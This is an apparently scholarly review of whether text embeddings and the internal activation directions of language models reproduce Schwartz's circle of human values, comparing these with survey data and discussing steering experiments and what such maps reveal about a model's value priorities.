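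This objection applies to Schwartz's circle too, since much of the evidence that it is universal comes from translated questionnaires. However, the circle tended to fit better in more developed countries, at least on the axis from growth to self-protection. Meaning alone would not produce this pattern if all the translations were equally good and all respondents understood them equally well. But respondents may not have understood them equally well, because education seems to affect how people organise the meanings of values.

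### What sentence embeddings changed

Arnulf and colleagues had expected their method to fail on the personality questionnaire. People who write such questionnaires often avoid near-synonyms and ask about a wide range of behaviour, so one answer is less useful for predicting the next. Another possible explanation is that the text methods of 2014 were too crude.

Later results support the second explanation at least in part. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* used data from 502 German-speaking people who answered the same short personality questionnaire, the NEO-FFI, and a questionnaire on personality problems. The best model explained 49% of the variance in how strongly the traits in one questionnaire correlated with those in the other, and the worst explained less than 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.4%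 from 2014, because they leave out whether a correlation is positive or negative and concern links between two questionnaires. They still show that the wording of personality items is informative and that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, embedded 4,452 personality items with mpnet-personality, a model they had trained on pairs of such items. They used it to predict how strongly people's answers correlate, ignoring whether the correlation is positive or negative. The predictions correlated with the observed strengths at 0.96 for items in the training data and 0.64 for items outside it. For whole scales, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The gap shows how much a model can learn from survey data about particular items, beyond what it can work out from the wording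 of new ones.

In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan tested a general-purpose embedding model before and after they trained it on contradictions and survey answers. For the test, they collected new data from 387 Americans (after exclusions), using 246 items on work, mental health, personality, social psychology and attitudes.

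| Correlation between predicted and observed values | General-purpose model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of single items | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Pairs of whole scales | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Much of the accuracy therefore came from the further training. The general-purpose model gave too much weight to incidental words. It rated "I often feel blue" about as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28). The first two statements share the word "often", but only the first and third concern depression.

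Whole scales are easier to predict than single items, probably because averaging several items reduces the effect of such words. This may help explain why Pellert and colleagues reached 0.74 for values without training a model on survey answers. They averaged three items per value, subtracted what all the items share, and used a much larger model than Hommel and Arslan. Their questionnaire also has no reverse-keyed items.

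Accuracy also depended on the subject. The trained model's predictions for single items correlated at 0.75 with the observed correlations within work psychology, but only at 0.34 within attitudes. The organisational surveys that Arnulf and colleagues studied are therefore among the most predictable kind. Results from one type of questionnaire are a poor guide to another, so values have to be tested separately.

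Other researchers have used embeddings to recover the groups of items in a questionnaire. In *Pseudo Factor Analysis of Language Embedding Similarity Matrices*, Guenole, D'Urso and colleagues (2024) developed a method that runs a factor analysis on the similarities between the items' embeddings instead of the correlations between people's answers. According to Yanitski and Westbury, the 2025 version of this work largely recovered the five and six broad traits of two large personality questionnaires. The researchers had set the number of traits in advance and rotated the result towards the expected structure, both of which make recovery easier. Even so, the congruence with factors from people's answers was often below 0.85.

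Clinical questionnaires give similar results. In a 2025 study described by Yanitski and Westbury, Milano and colleagues examined four questionnaires, including one on depression, anxiety and stress. On average, more than 70% of the items measuring a construct belonged most strongly to the same component of the text similarities. For another clinical scale, Ravenda and colleagues found the same factors in the text as in people's answers.

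Repeated phrases do not seem to explain all of this. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 paraphrases of every item in three questionnaires, without the questionnaires' stock phrases. The average embeddings of each item's paraphrases still formed the expected groups. The researchers then used this structure as a starting assumption for analysing survey answers. With 50 respondents, they estimated how strongly items relate to their factors as precisely as a conventional analysis would with 70 to 82. Some of this gain came from the researchers also specifying which items should belong together.

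### Where meaning and answers diverge

A questionnaire's proposed structure specifies which items belong together. In *SEMbeddings* (2025), Feraco and Toffalini tested whether text similarities can show that this structure is wrong before anyone answers the questionnaire. They used 96 items about 24 character strengths, such as kindness and bravery. A test of fit checks how well the proposed structure reproduces a table of similarities or correlations.

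Every structure that fitted the text similarities also fitted people's answers, but so did about half of those that didn't fit the text. A poor fit to the text was therefore close to uninformative about whether a structure would fit the answers, though a good fit was encouraging. One likely reason is that embeddings also reflect similarities that hardly affect people's answers, such as a shared topic or turn of phrase, and these can make a sound structure fit the text badly.

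Feraco and Toffalini measured text similarity in that study with mpnet-personality, a model that Wulff and Mata had already trained on other people's survey answers. The correlation of 0.67 between text similarities and answers therefore doesn't show how well wording alone can predict answers.

Items can also correlate without being similar in meaning, as insomnia and physical complaints did in Kojima and colleagues' study of psychiatric symptoms. Symptoms can cause one another, an idea Yanitski and Westbury cite from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, and this could explain such cases. A panic attack can make someone worry about the next one, and the worry can make them avoid places where it might happen. Panic, worry and avoidance would then be common in the same people, even if the descriptions of them had little in common.

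Feng and colleagues note that in Kojima's data, factors derived from patients' answers were more strongly linked to their diagnostic histories than factors derived from the wording of the questions, so the answers contained information about the patients that the wording lacked.

Values could have similar links. Someone who grew up in poverty might come to care about both wealth and family loyalty, although the two have little in common in meaning. If many people had this history, the two values would correlate in a survey, but an embedding model could detect the link only if texts often mentioned them together.

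### What agreement can establish

Yanitski and Westbury use the term semantic-behavioral coherence for the agreement between the structure of a questionnaire's meanings and the structure of people's answers. The correlation of 0.74 for the PVQ-RR is one measure of this coherence. They describe it as a property of a questionnaire given a particular embedding model. The choice of model matters because the five models that Pellert and colleagues tested produced maps of very different quality from the same 57 items.

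When coherence is low, Yanitski and Westbury suggest looking for ambiguous wording, reasons behind people's answers that the items do not mention, or a real difference between how people talk about something and how they behave. They read high coherence as evidence for the construct the questionnaire is meant to measure, following Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to behaviour and to other constructs. A tendency for items with similar meanings to get similar answers is one such relation.

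Borsboom and colleagues objected to this view of validity in 2004, arguing that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in people's results. A thermometer, for instance, measures temperature because temperature makes the liquid expand. If its readings also fit a theory of weather, that is evidence that it measures temperature, but it is not what makes the thermometer valid. By their argument, a close match between the text of the questions and people's answers can support the claim that a questionnaire measures values, but cannot establish it.

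The semantic theory makes the objection more pressing. Suppose respondents had no stable values, picked their first answer on a whim, and then answered the remaining questions consistently with it. Items with similar meanings would still correlate, and the embeddings would still match the answers. This is an extreme case, but Arnulf and colleagues cite research in which people answered questions about subjects they had no opinion on, and even about fictitious ones. To rule out this possibility, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as whether people's scores predict their behavior.

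Consistency explains why people give similar answers to "having a good time" and "enjoying life's pleasures". It doesn't explain why values on opposite sides of the value circle should conflict, because someone can want both wealth and equality without contradicting themselves. Either people already think of these goals as opposites, or pursuing one makes the other harder to achieve. Asking people what values mean can show whether the first explanation is plausible.

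### How similar do people think values are?

In seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked questions such as how similar wealth and power are. A person can answer this without caring about either.

They used Schwartz's older list of 57 values, such as "freedom" and "social order", which he had sorted into ten value types and four higher-order groups. In most of the studies, they used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn the judgements into a map, then compared it with the layout the theory predicts. Their measure of fit is 1 if the two layouts are identical after rotation, mirroring and resizing.

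| Study | Participants | Task | Fit to Schwartz's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 psychology students | Rate the similarity of every pair of 16 values | 0.86 |
| 2 | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | Rate the similarity of every pair of the ten value types | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| 3 | 156 psychology students | Compare the 57 values with the ten value types | 0.80 |
| 4 | 107 adults recruited online | Compare the 57 values with the four higher-order groups | 0.68 |
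| 5 | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | Place each value on the theory's two main dimensions | 0.73 and 0.72 |
| 6 | 129 adults recruited online | Sort the 57 values into piles | 0.49 |
| 7 | 152 adults recruited online | Arrange the 57 values on a screen, with similar ones close together | 0.71 |

All of these fits were much better than chance. The fits for single values are also conservative, because the predicted layout put all the values of a higher-order group at the same point, so even a perfect circle would not have scored 1.

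The studies differ in how much of the theory participants saw. In Study 2 they read a short definition of each value type, and in Study 5 they read a summary of the theory. Studies 3 and 4 used the theory's categories for comparison. Only Studies 1, 6 and 7 gave participants just the values, with fits of 0.86, 0.49 and 0.71. So people can produce something like the circle from meaning alone, but less reliably than the high figures from Study 2 suggest.

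In the pile-sorting study, the map had one main contrast instead of the theory's two. Participants grouped openness to change with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence. This separates personal goals from social ones but largely misses the contrast between growth and self-protection. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the task may be partly responsible, since some people make only a few large piles, which hide finer distinctions. But ratings of importance show a similar tendency. Schwartz and Cieciuch's groups agreed more consistently on the axis from social to personal values than on the axis from growth to self-protection.

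Judgements of meaning and ratings of importance also depart from the theory on some of the same values. In Study 5, British participants put eight values, including wisdom, inner harmony and true friendship, on the wrong side of a dimension. Earlier cross-cultural research on importance had already found six of the eight in inconsistent positions. If the two methods agreed only because both roughly fit the theory, there would be no reason to expect them to share these exceptions. Eight values are too few to settle the matter, but if embeddings showed the same exceptions, that would be evidence against the idea that they only reflect a memorised theory.

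Study 7 allows the most direct comparison, because the same people also rated how important each value was to them. The map from their similarity judgements and the map from their importance ratings matched at 0.74. This figure measures agreement between two maps, so its closer counterpart for embeddings is the pair of congruence coefficients, 0.88 and 0.82, rather than the correlation that Pellert and colleagues found, which was also 0.74. The coefficients are higher, but the comparison favours the embeddings, because Study 7 mapped 57 single values with data from 152 people, while Pellert and colleagues mapped 19 averages and compared them with data from more than 50,000.

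Coelho and colleagues also tested each person's arrangement separately. For 90 of the 152 participants (59%), it resembled Schwartz's model more closely than expected by chance. The fit tended to be better for people with more education (a correlation of 0.28), perhaps because they understood the abstract terms better. Differences in education could therefore partly explain why the circle fits less well in less developed countries, even if people's motives were organised the same way everywhere.

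### A much weaker link with importance

An earlier study, however, seems to suggest that similarity in meaning is a weak predictor of how people rate values. Coelho and colleagues report that Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) compared how similar people judged two values to be with how far apart they rated them in importance, and found a correlation of only −0.26. A negative correlation is expected, because values with similar meanings should differ less in importance, but similarity accounted for just 7% of the variance.

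Much of the contrast between the two results may come from what each study compared with meaning. Coelho and colleagues used correlations between importance ratings. Pakizeh and colleagues used differences in importance, which also depend on how popular each value is. For two values x and y, the average squared difference between a person's ratings is

E(x − y)² = (mₓ − mᵧ)² + sₓ² + sᵧ² − 2r·sₓ·sᵧ

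Here m is a value's average rating, s is the standard deviation of its ratings across people, and r is the correlation between the two values. Only the last term contains the value structure. The first term reflects value priorities, which the circle does not predict.

The first term can be large even for neighbouring values on the circle. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's median group, achievement and power–dominance were 1.48 points apart, which adds 2.2 to the average squared difference. If both standard deviations were 1, raising the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 would lower that average by only 2. Achievement and power–dominance could therefore have a larger average squared difference than two equally popular values on opposite sides of the circle. A correlation as weak as −0.26 is compatible with a close match between meaning and value structure, but it does show that similarity of meaning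 is a poor guide to whether people find two values equally important.

Two values can also seem similar in meaning but conflict as motivations. Coelho and colleagues give the example of someone who associates wealth with helpfulness because doctors earn money by saving lives. That person may judge the two values to be similar but still feel torn between them when deciding whether to give money to a beggar.

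### What the embeddings most plausibly capture

Judging similarity is closer to what an embedding model does than rating importance, since the model isn't trained to predict what anyone finds important. Yanitski and Westbury cite research showing that similarities between word vectors predict people's similarity judgements nearly as well as people agree with one another. The simplest explanation of Pellert and colleagues' result is therefore that the embeddings approximate people's shared concepts of values, and match the survey because those concepts resemble the structure of people's answers. If so, even a perfect measure of meaning would match the survey imperfectly, as people's own similarity judgements did in Study 7.

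It is less clear why the concepts and the answers resemble each other. Respondents may partly answer by meaning, as the semantic theory holds. But people may also learn what values mean by seeing which goals others pursue together and which they have to choose between. Their writing would then contain second-hand information about motives, some of which would end up in the embeddings. Coelho and colleagues favour a real connection between the conceptual and motivational sides of values, which they conclude are distinct but convergent. Universalism and benevolence both predict altruism, which they attribute to a shared motivation. That argument is stronger for altruistic acts than for altruism measured by another questionnaire, where similar wording could produce the same correlation.

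A study could separate these explanations by asking the same people to judge how similar the PVQ-RR's items are in meaning and to rate how much each item is like them. If adding the embeddings to the similarity judgements didn't improve predictions of the correlations between ratings, shared concepts would be a sufficient explanation. If it did, the text would contain information that isn't in people's judgements of meaning about how they combine values.

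## Does the value circle also appear inside models that generate text?

Part of the value circle also appears inside models that generate text. These models represent text internally as vectors, which researchers can use to compute a direction for each value and check whether the directions form Schwartz's circle. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *Steering Geometry*, and found a rank correlation of up to 0.51 with an idealised version of the circle. The match was weaker after the model had been trained to follow instructions, and in other chat models the directions fit the circle of ten values little better than random directions do. Almost all of this work compares models with the theory, so its results are not directly comparable with the correlation of 0.74 between embeddings and people's answers.

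### Computing a direction for a value

A text-generating model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every piece of the text, and the numbers in these vectors are called activations. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, each vector has 3,584 numbers.

The activations for a sentence about tradition also reflect its grammar, topic and tone. To isolate the value, researchers collect answers that express it and answers that do not, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. With n pairs of answers, the direction is

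v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation vector at a chosen layer for an answer that expresses the value, and aᵢ⁻ is the vector for its counterpart. Suppose activations had only two entries. Two answers that express tradition have the activations (4, 6) and (6, 2), and their counterparts have (1, 6) and (3, 2). Both differences are (3, 0), so the direction is (3, 0). The second entry, which might represent the topic, varies from pair to pair but cancels out within each pair.

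This works only if the two answers in a pair share everything except the value. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security. Words such as "digital" and "financial" were common only in the texts that expressed it, and only three of the 25 most frequent context words in each set appeared in both. A direction computed from these texts would partly represent computers and money. Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value while keeping the setting, which raised the number of shared words to 17. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets and used the direction along which it separates them, a direction closely related to the mean difference.

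Researchers also use such directions for steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, which shifts its answers towards the value. They can therefore test a direction by its effect on the model's answers and by its position relative to the directions for other values.

### Comparing 20 directions with a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues took most of their examples from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values they express. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote a neutral answer to the same question. With another 911 examples based on psychological questionnaires, the dataset has 26,428 examples covering 20 values. These are the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory plus "universalism–objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an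 unbiased view of the world. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were acceptable.

They used 200 examples per value to compute 20 directions, subtracted the average direction from each, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. SQuID does the same subtraction, so the evidence is again which pairs have negative similarity.

The standard of comparison was a circle with the 20 values evenly spaced, 18 degrees apart. For two values that are k steps apart, the predicted similarity is

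T = cos(18° × k)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for values on opposite sides. Abootorabi and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities of all 190 pairs. The table shows the results for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has only learned to continue text, and for the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

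| Source of the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations for answers that express the value | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference of sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Rotation towards the mean difference | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Path guided by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Training to change the output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

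The best method first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. This can help separate concepts that overlap in the original activations.

Unlike the others, the three methods in the last row adjust a direction until adding it makes the model more often choose the answer that expresses the value. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, these directions raised the share of such choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the other methods. They steered the model almost as well but showed no sign of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that these methods accept any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses it to represent the value. But in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the trained directions gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points,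 while three of the other methods gained more than 17, so the trained directions may have failed to form a circle there partly because they were worse directions.

The circle therefore seems to appear in how a model represents texts that express values. Embeddings of questionnaire items show something similar, since both methods compare the vectors of texts that people wrote about what matters to them.

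Within each family, larger models matched better. For the mean difference, the match rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion. Comparisons across families are less clear. Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, less than a Qwen3.5 model about an eighth of its size. Abootorabi and colleagues report two mean-difference figures for Llama-3.1-8B: 0.37 in their comparison of model families and 0.50 in their comparison of methods. The higher figure would put it ahead of Qwen3.5-9B, so small differences between families should be treated cautiously.

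Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method. This matters because the models people talk to have had this training. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show which part of the training causes the drop.

### How much of the match comes from the examples?

The 9,324 arguments yield 25,517 examples, so each argument appears under almost three values on average. An argument for trying new and enjoyable things might count towards both stimulation and hedonism. That would make the two directions more similar, even if the model represented the two concepts separately. If crowdworkers often assigned neighbouring values to the same argument, the examples already contained part of the circle.

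Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether overlapping labels inflate the correlation by making a new selection of examples, favoring arguments with a single label. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the best method and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the plain mean difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. They attribute the decline partly to the changed mix of examples, noting that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B. But the raw activations are averages over the same answers, so overlapping labels would inflate their correlation too. About half of the new examples still had several labels, and it is unclear how far the correlation would fall without them.

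The exact wording seems to matter less. When a language model paraphrased all the questions and answers, the mean difference still reached 0.46 and the best method 0.44. The paraphrasing also addresses the concern that people had written most of the answers that express a value, while a language model had written the neutral ones. After paraphrasing, all the answers came from the same model.

Some of the improvement over raw activations may come from subtracting the average. In the raw activations, closely related values were only 0.0009 more similar than values from opposing groups, compared with 0.40 for the best directions. A gap this small is typical of vectors that still share a large common component. If Abootorabi and colleagues did not subtract the average from the raw activations, 0.22 understates how much of the circle those activations contain.

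The p-value for the correlation of 0.51, which is below 10⁻¹³, is too optimistic, because it treats the 190 pairs as independent.

### Does pushing one value move the others?

If the directions reflect how a model relates values to one another, steering it towards achievement should also increase its preference for power, and by more than its preference for universalism. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering a model towards each of 20 values in turn and measuring how often it chose the answers that express each of the other 19, which gave 380 changes in accuracy.

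Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average change for each direction and for each target value, because some directions raise accuracy on almost every value and some values are easy to raise with almost any direction. They then averaged the remaining changes by distance on the circle, from one step to ten, and checked whether the averages declined with distance.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the effect declined at every step. The four methods based on differences in activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions trained to change the output scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen3.5-9B and below zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Each score comes from only ten averages, so it is imprecise, but the scores of the two kinds of method do not overlap in either model.

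Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the scores show only that opposing values gained less than compatible ones. Subtracting the average change makes some scores negative, just as it does for similarities. Suppose steering towards achievement raises accuracy by 8 points for power, 4 for tradition and 0 for universalism. Subtracting the average of 4 gives +4, 0 and −4, so universalism looks suppressed even though its accuracy did not change.

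Overlapping labels could also contribute to this pattern. If a test question for power comes from an argument that also expresses achievement, steering the model towards achievement should help it choose that answer. The transfer test adds evidence about the model's behaviour, but it relies on the same labels as the comparison with the circle.

Abootorabi and colleagues also asked what best predicts whether steering affects other values in the expected way. Across seven methods and two models, this outcome correlated at 0.84 with the match to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain in accuracy on the target value. With only 14 observations, these figures are too close to show that the match to the circle is the better predictor.

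### Weaker traces in chat models

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, researchers collected instruction-tuned models' responses to 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, once without special instructions and once after telling the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response expressed the value. For each value, the researchers computed a mean difference in each condition, which gave two directions. They then extracted what the two directions had in common, which gave one shared direction for each of the ten values.

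In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among these ten directions. For ten unrelated directions of equal length, they would account for 2/9, or 22%, so the shared directions lie close to a plane. The values need to lie close to a plane to form a circle on a flat map, but they could lie on it in any order.

To check the order, the researchers rotated and resized the map to fit Schwartz's circle as well as possible. They measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect and repeated the procedure with random directions.

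| Model | Four higher-order groups | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fit of 0.6 to 0.7 in the table for the four groups is only slightly higher than random directions would give. Four points have only three independent dimensions once their average is removed, and any two planes through the centre of a three-dimensional space share a line, so two flat maps of four points always agree along one direction. If both maps are equally wide in all directions and otherwise random, the average fit is 7/12, or about 0.58.

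With ten values, chance agreement is lower, but the fit is also lower. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly fits better than random directions, and the margin is small. The researchers emphasise that all three models fit better than shuffled value labels, which gave a fit of about 0.17, but this baseline is easier to beat.

The individual directions nevertheless seem to represent more than particular English words. The researchers computed directions from English text and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B while it answered a values questionnaire in other languages. Directions from responses without special instructions raised the ratings for the target value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1 points on a six-point scale in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. A model can therefore have a usable direction for each value without arranging them in Schwartz's order.

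Jin and colleagues found similarly mixed results in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of people. A simpler possibility is that all ten directions share a component that makes opposing values look alike, as happens in raw embeddings. The paper does not describe subtracting the average direction to remove such a component. Repeating the comparison with the average subtracted would test this explanation.

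### A match with the theory is not a match with people

Pellert and colleagues compared embeddings with the answers of more than 50,000 people. The studies of Schwartz's values by Abootorabi, Jin and their colleagues, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, use the theory as the standard instead. Human data only roughly follow the theory's ideal circle, so a model that reproduced people's answers exactly would not get a perfect score on the test in *Steering Geometry*.

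The order of the values makes the shortfall larger. Abootorabi and colleagues use the order from Schwartz's 2012 paper, which places universalism next to self-direction and benevolence between universalism and humility. The later circle seems to swap universalism and benevolence. The similarities predicted by two evenly spaced circles that differ only in this swap correlate at about 0.8, so a model whose directions perfectly copied the later circle would score about 0.8 on this kind of test. Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge that human data match the idealised circle only approximately, but they do not report how well people's answers would score. It is therefore hard to say whether 0.51 is far from the human level or fairly close to it.

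Apart from universalism–objectivity, the directions correspond to the 19 value dimensions in the questionnaire, so a direct comparison would be simple. Researchers could compare the similarities between these 19 directions with the human correlations, as Pellert and colleagues did for embeddings. They could then see whether the directions match the human data or the theory where the two disagree.

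A further problem is that labellers use Schwartz's definitions to decide which texts express achievement and which express power. Crowdworkers labelled most of the examples in *Steering Geometry*, and GPT-4o-mini labelled those in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. GPT-4o wrote the texts that Jin and colleagues used. If a labeller treats neighbouring values as similar, the directions for those values will be similar too.

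The clearest case is a system in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that imitates how particular people behave online. A language model proposes several actions, and a second model, called the verifier, picks the one that best fits the person's values. Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier on real behaviour from Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, but the value scores attached to this behaviour came from an automatic tool that rates texts on Schwartz's ten values, so they are not a fully independent human standard. If the tool tends to give similar scores to neighbouring values, the verifier can learn the circle from these scores even if the circle is absent from the behaviour itself.

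Training brought the verifier's internal vectors closer to Schwartz's order. Zhang and colleagues measured this by placing the vectors on a plane and calculating the share of pairs in the right order around the circle, after choosing the best starting point. With power and security left out, the score rose from 0.48 before training to 0.75 afterwards. Because the improvement came from training on Schwartz scores, it is poor evidence that language models develop the circle by themselves.

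Even 0.75 is only slightly above the average for random orders, which is about 0.7. Random orders do this well because the score uses the best starting point. Eight values in exactly the reverse order would still score 0.57. The score before training is lower than that, so Zhang and colleagues may not have calculated it quite as they describe.

Two other studies do use a human standard, though neither compares value directions with Schwartz survey data. Kang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to answer questionnaires in different roles and changed features inside the models. They used the results to infer causal graphs, which show how a change in one value affects others. Abootorabi and colleagues report that these graphs differed from human reference graphs but still helped to steer the models with fewer side effects. A model's values can therefore have a consistent structure that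 helps predict its behaviour, even if that structure differs from people's.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) studied three much broader kinds of value: moral, grammatical and economic good. It used 68 sentences in which moral content and grammatical quality varied independently. People's moral and grammatical ratings of these sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

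The same confusion appeared in the activations. Cho and colleagues computed mean-difference directions for moral and grammatical good and measured how far each sentence lay along them. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two positions correlated at 0.75. When they reversed the moral component of the activations, the model's ratings no longer showed the confusion, which suggests that the moral direction was causing it. The closed models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not confuse morality with grammar, although some confused it with economic value.

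A test of the value circle could miss this kind of error. Suppose a model's directions for all of Schwartz's values shared a large component for general moral approval. Subtracting the average direction would remove that component, and the remaining directions could still form a perfect circle, even though the model treats achievement, tradition and universalism as more alike than people do. Cho and colleagues could detect the error because they compared the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same sentences.

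## What would agreement show about the values a model holds?

A perfect match between a model's embeddings and the human value map would show that the model relates values to one another as people do, but not which values it favours. Chat models rank values when asked, but their answers depend on the prompt. In the most direct comparison so far, those answers also poorly predicted the replies the models were likely to give users. A claim about a model's own values therefore needs evidence from its behaviour as well as from its embeddings and answers.

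### One map, opposite priorities

Suppose someone asks a chat model whether to leave the family business for a riskier career. At least four things about the model could affect its reply, and each needs its own test.

| | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the value structure | Treating tradition and stimulation as hard to combine | Similarities between embeddings |
| Ranking values | Placing security above stimulation | Relative ratings, or choices between two values |
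| Endorsing a value when asked | Rating a cautious person as "very much like me" | A questionnaire |
| Acting on a value | Advising people to keep the safe job | Replies and actions in many situations |

A model can rank a value first without holding it. If a user tells a chat model to answer as a retired farmer, the model may put tradition first, but this only shows what the model predicts about retired farmers.

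Two models can also have the same value structure but different value priorities. For example, two chat models, A and B, might each rate four values in four sessions, with a slightly different prompt each time.

| | Power | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, session 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A, session 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| A, session 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A, session 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
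| B, session 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, session 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B, session 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B, session 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Model A rates benevolence and universalism above power and achievement in every session, and model B does the opposite. B's scores are A's scores with three points added to power and achievement and three points subtracted from benevolence and universalism. Adding a constant to a value's scores doesn't change its correlations with the other values, so all six correlations are the same in both models. For example, power correlates at 0.71 with achievement and at −1 with benevolence in both. MDS therefore produces the same map for each model.

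Two people can agree about which values conflict and still have different priorities. A monk and an investment banker may both believe that pursuing wealth makes it harder to treat everyone as an equal, but disagree about which matters more.

Embeddings contain even less information about priorities than these invented ratings do, because the model turns "It is important to her to be wealthy" into a vector without accepting or rejecting the statement.

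The human correlations summarise a population whose members have very different priorities, so they don't describe any individual's ranking of values. A model could match the correlations exactly and have the same ranking as almost any person in that population.

### Why the structure could still matter

A system that gives advice needs to represent which goals conflict. Someone who complains that a clinic treats poor patients worse than rich ones is appealing to universalism. A model that represented universalism as a form of benevolence might suggest that the staff be kinder, when the complaint is about unequal treatment. A distorted value map could reveal such misunderstandings before they cause harm, and a map that fits one culture much better than others could reveal a slant toward that culture.

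There is some evidence that models use the structure. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value, neighbouring values gained more than opposing ones. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a result that may point to a distortion. They instructed GPT-4o to emphasise one value at a time and then measured its priorities. Emphasising benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 points but its security score by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The benevolence score may also have risen little because it was already near the top of the scale, since most of the models they tested put benevolence among their highest values. That would not explain why security rose so much.

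A model with a badly distorted map of human values deserves a closer look. An accurate map offers less reassurance about the model's own values, because someone who wants to manipulate voters also benefits from knowing which values they find hard to combine. A poor map from an embedding model may also be weak evidence about a chat model, which can work through a conflict between values in words.

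### Comparing a model with single countries

Pellert and colleagues propose using their method to look for cultural bias. Schwartz and Cieciuch's data cover 49 cultural groups, so researchers could draw a separate map for each group and compute its congruence with a model's map. Pellert and colleagues expect the comparison to show how close a language model is to particular "cultural value orientations".

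The phrase "the values a model holds" suggests priorities, which a value map does not show. For example, Wang and colleagues found that their Chinese respondents' value circle generally agreed with the theory, although some values had distinctive positions. Yet these respondents gave the most importance to societal security, whereas benevolence–caring ranks first internationally. A model could therefore match the Chinese map closely and still rank values quite differently from Chinese respondents.

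Comparing structure would still be worthwhile. A model might place obedience to parents further from care for parents than its users' answers do, and this could affect its advice about families. But the differences between countries are small, and even the best embeddings differ from the pooled map more than most countries do. This mismatch could hide any resemblance to a particular country. One remedy would be to subtract the pooled correlations from each country's table and from the model's, then compare what remains. This would show whether the model shares the features that set a country apart.

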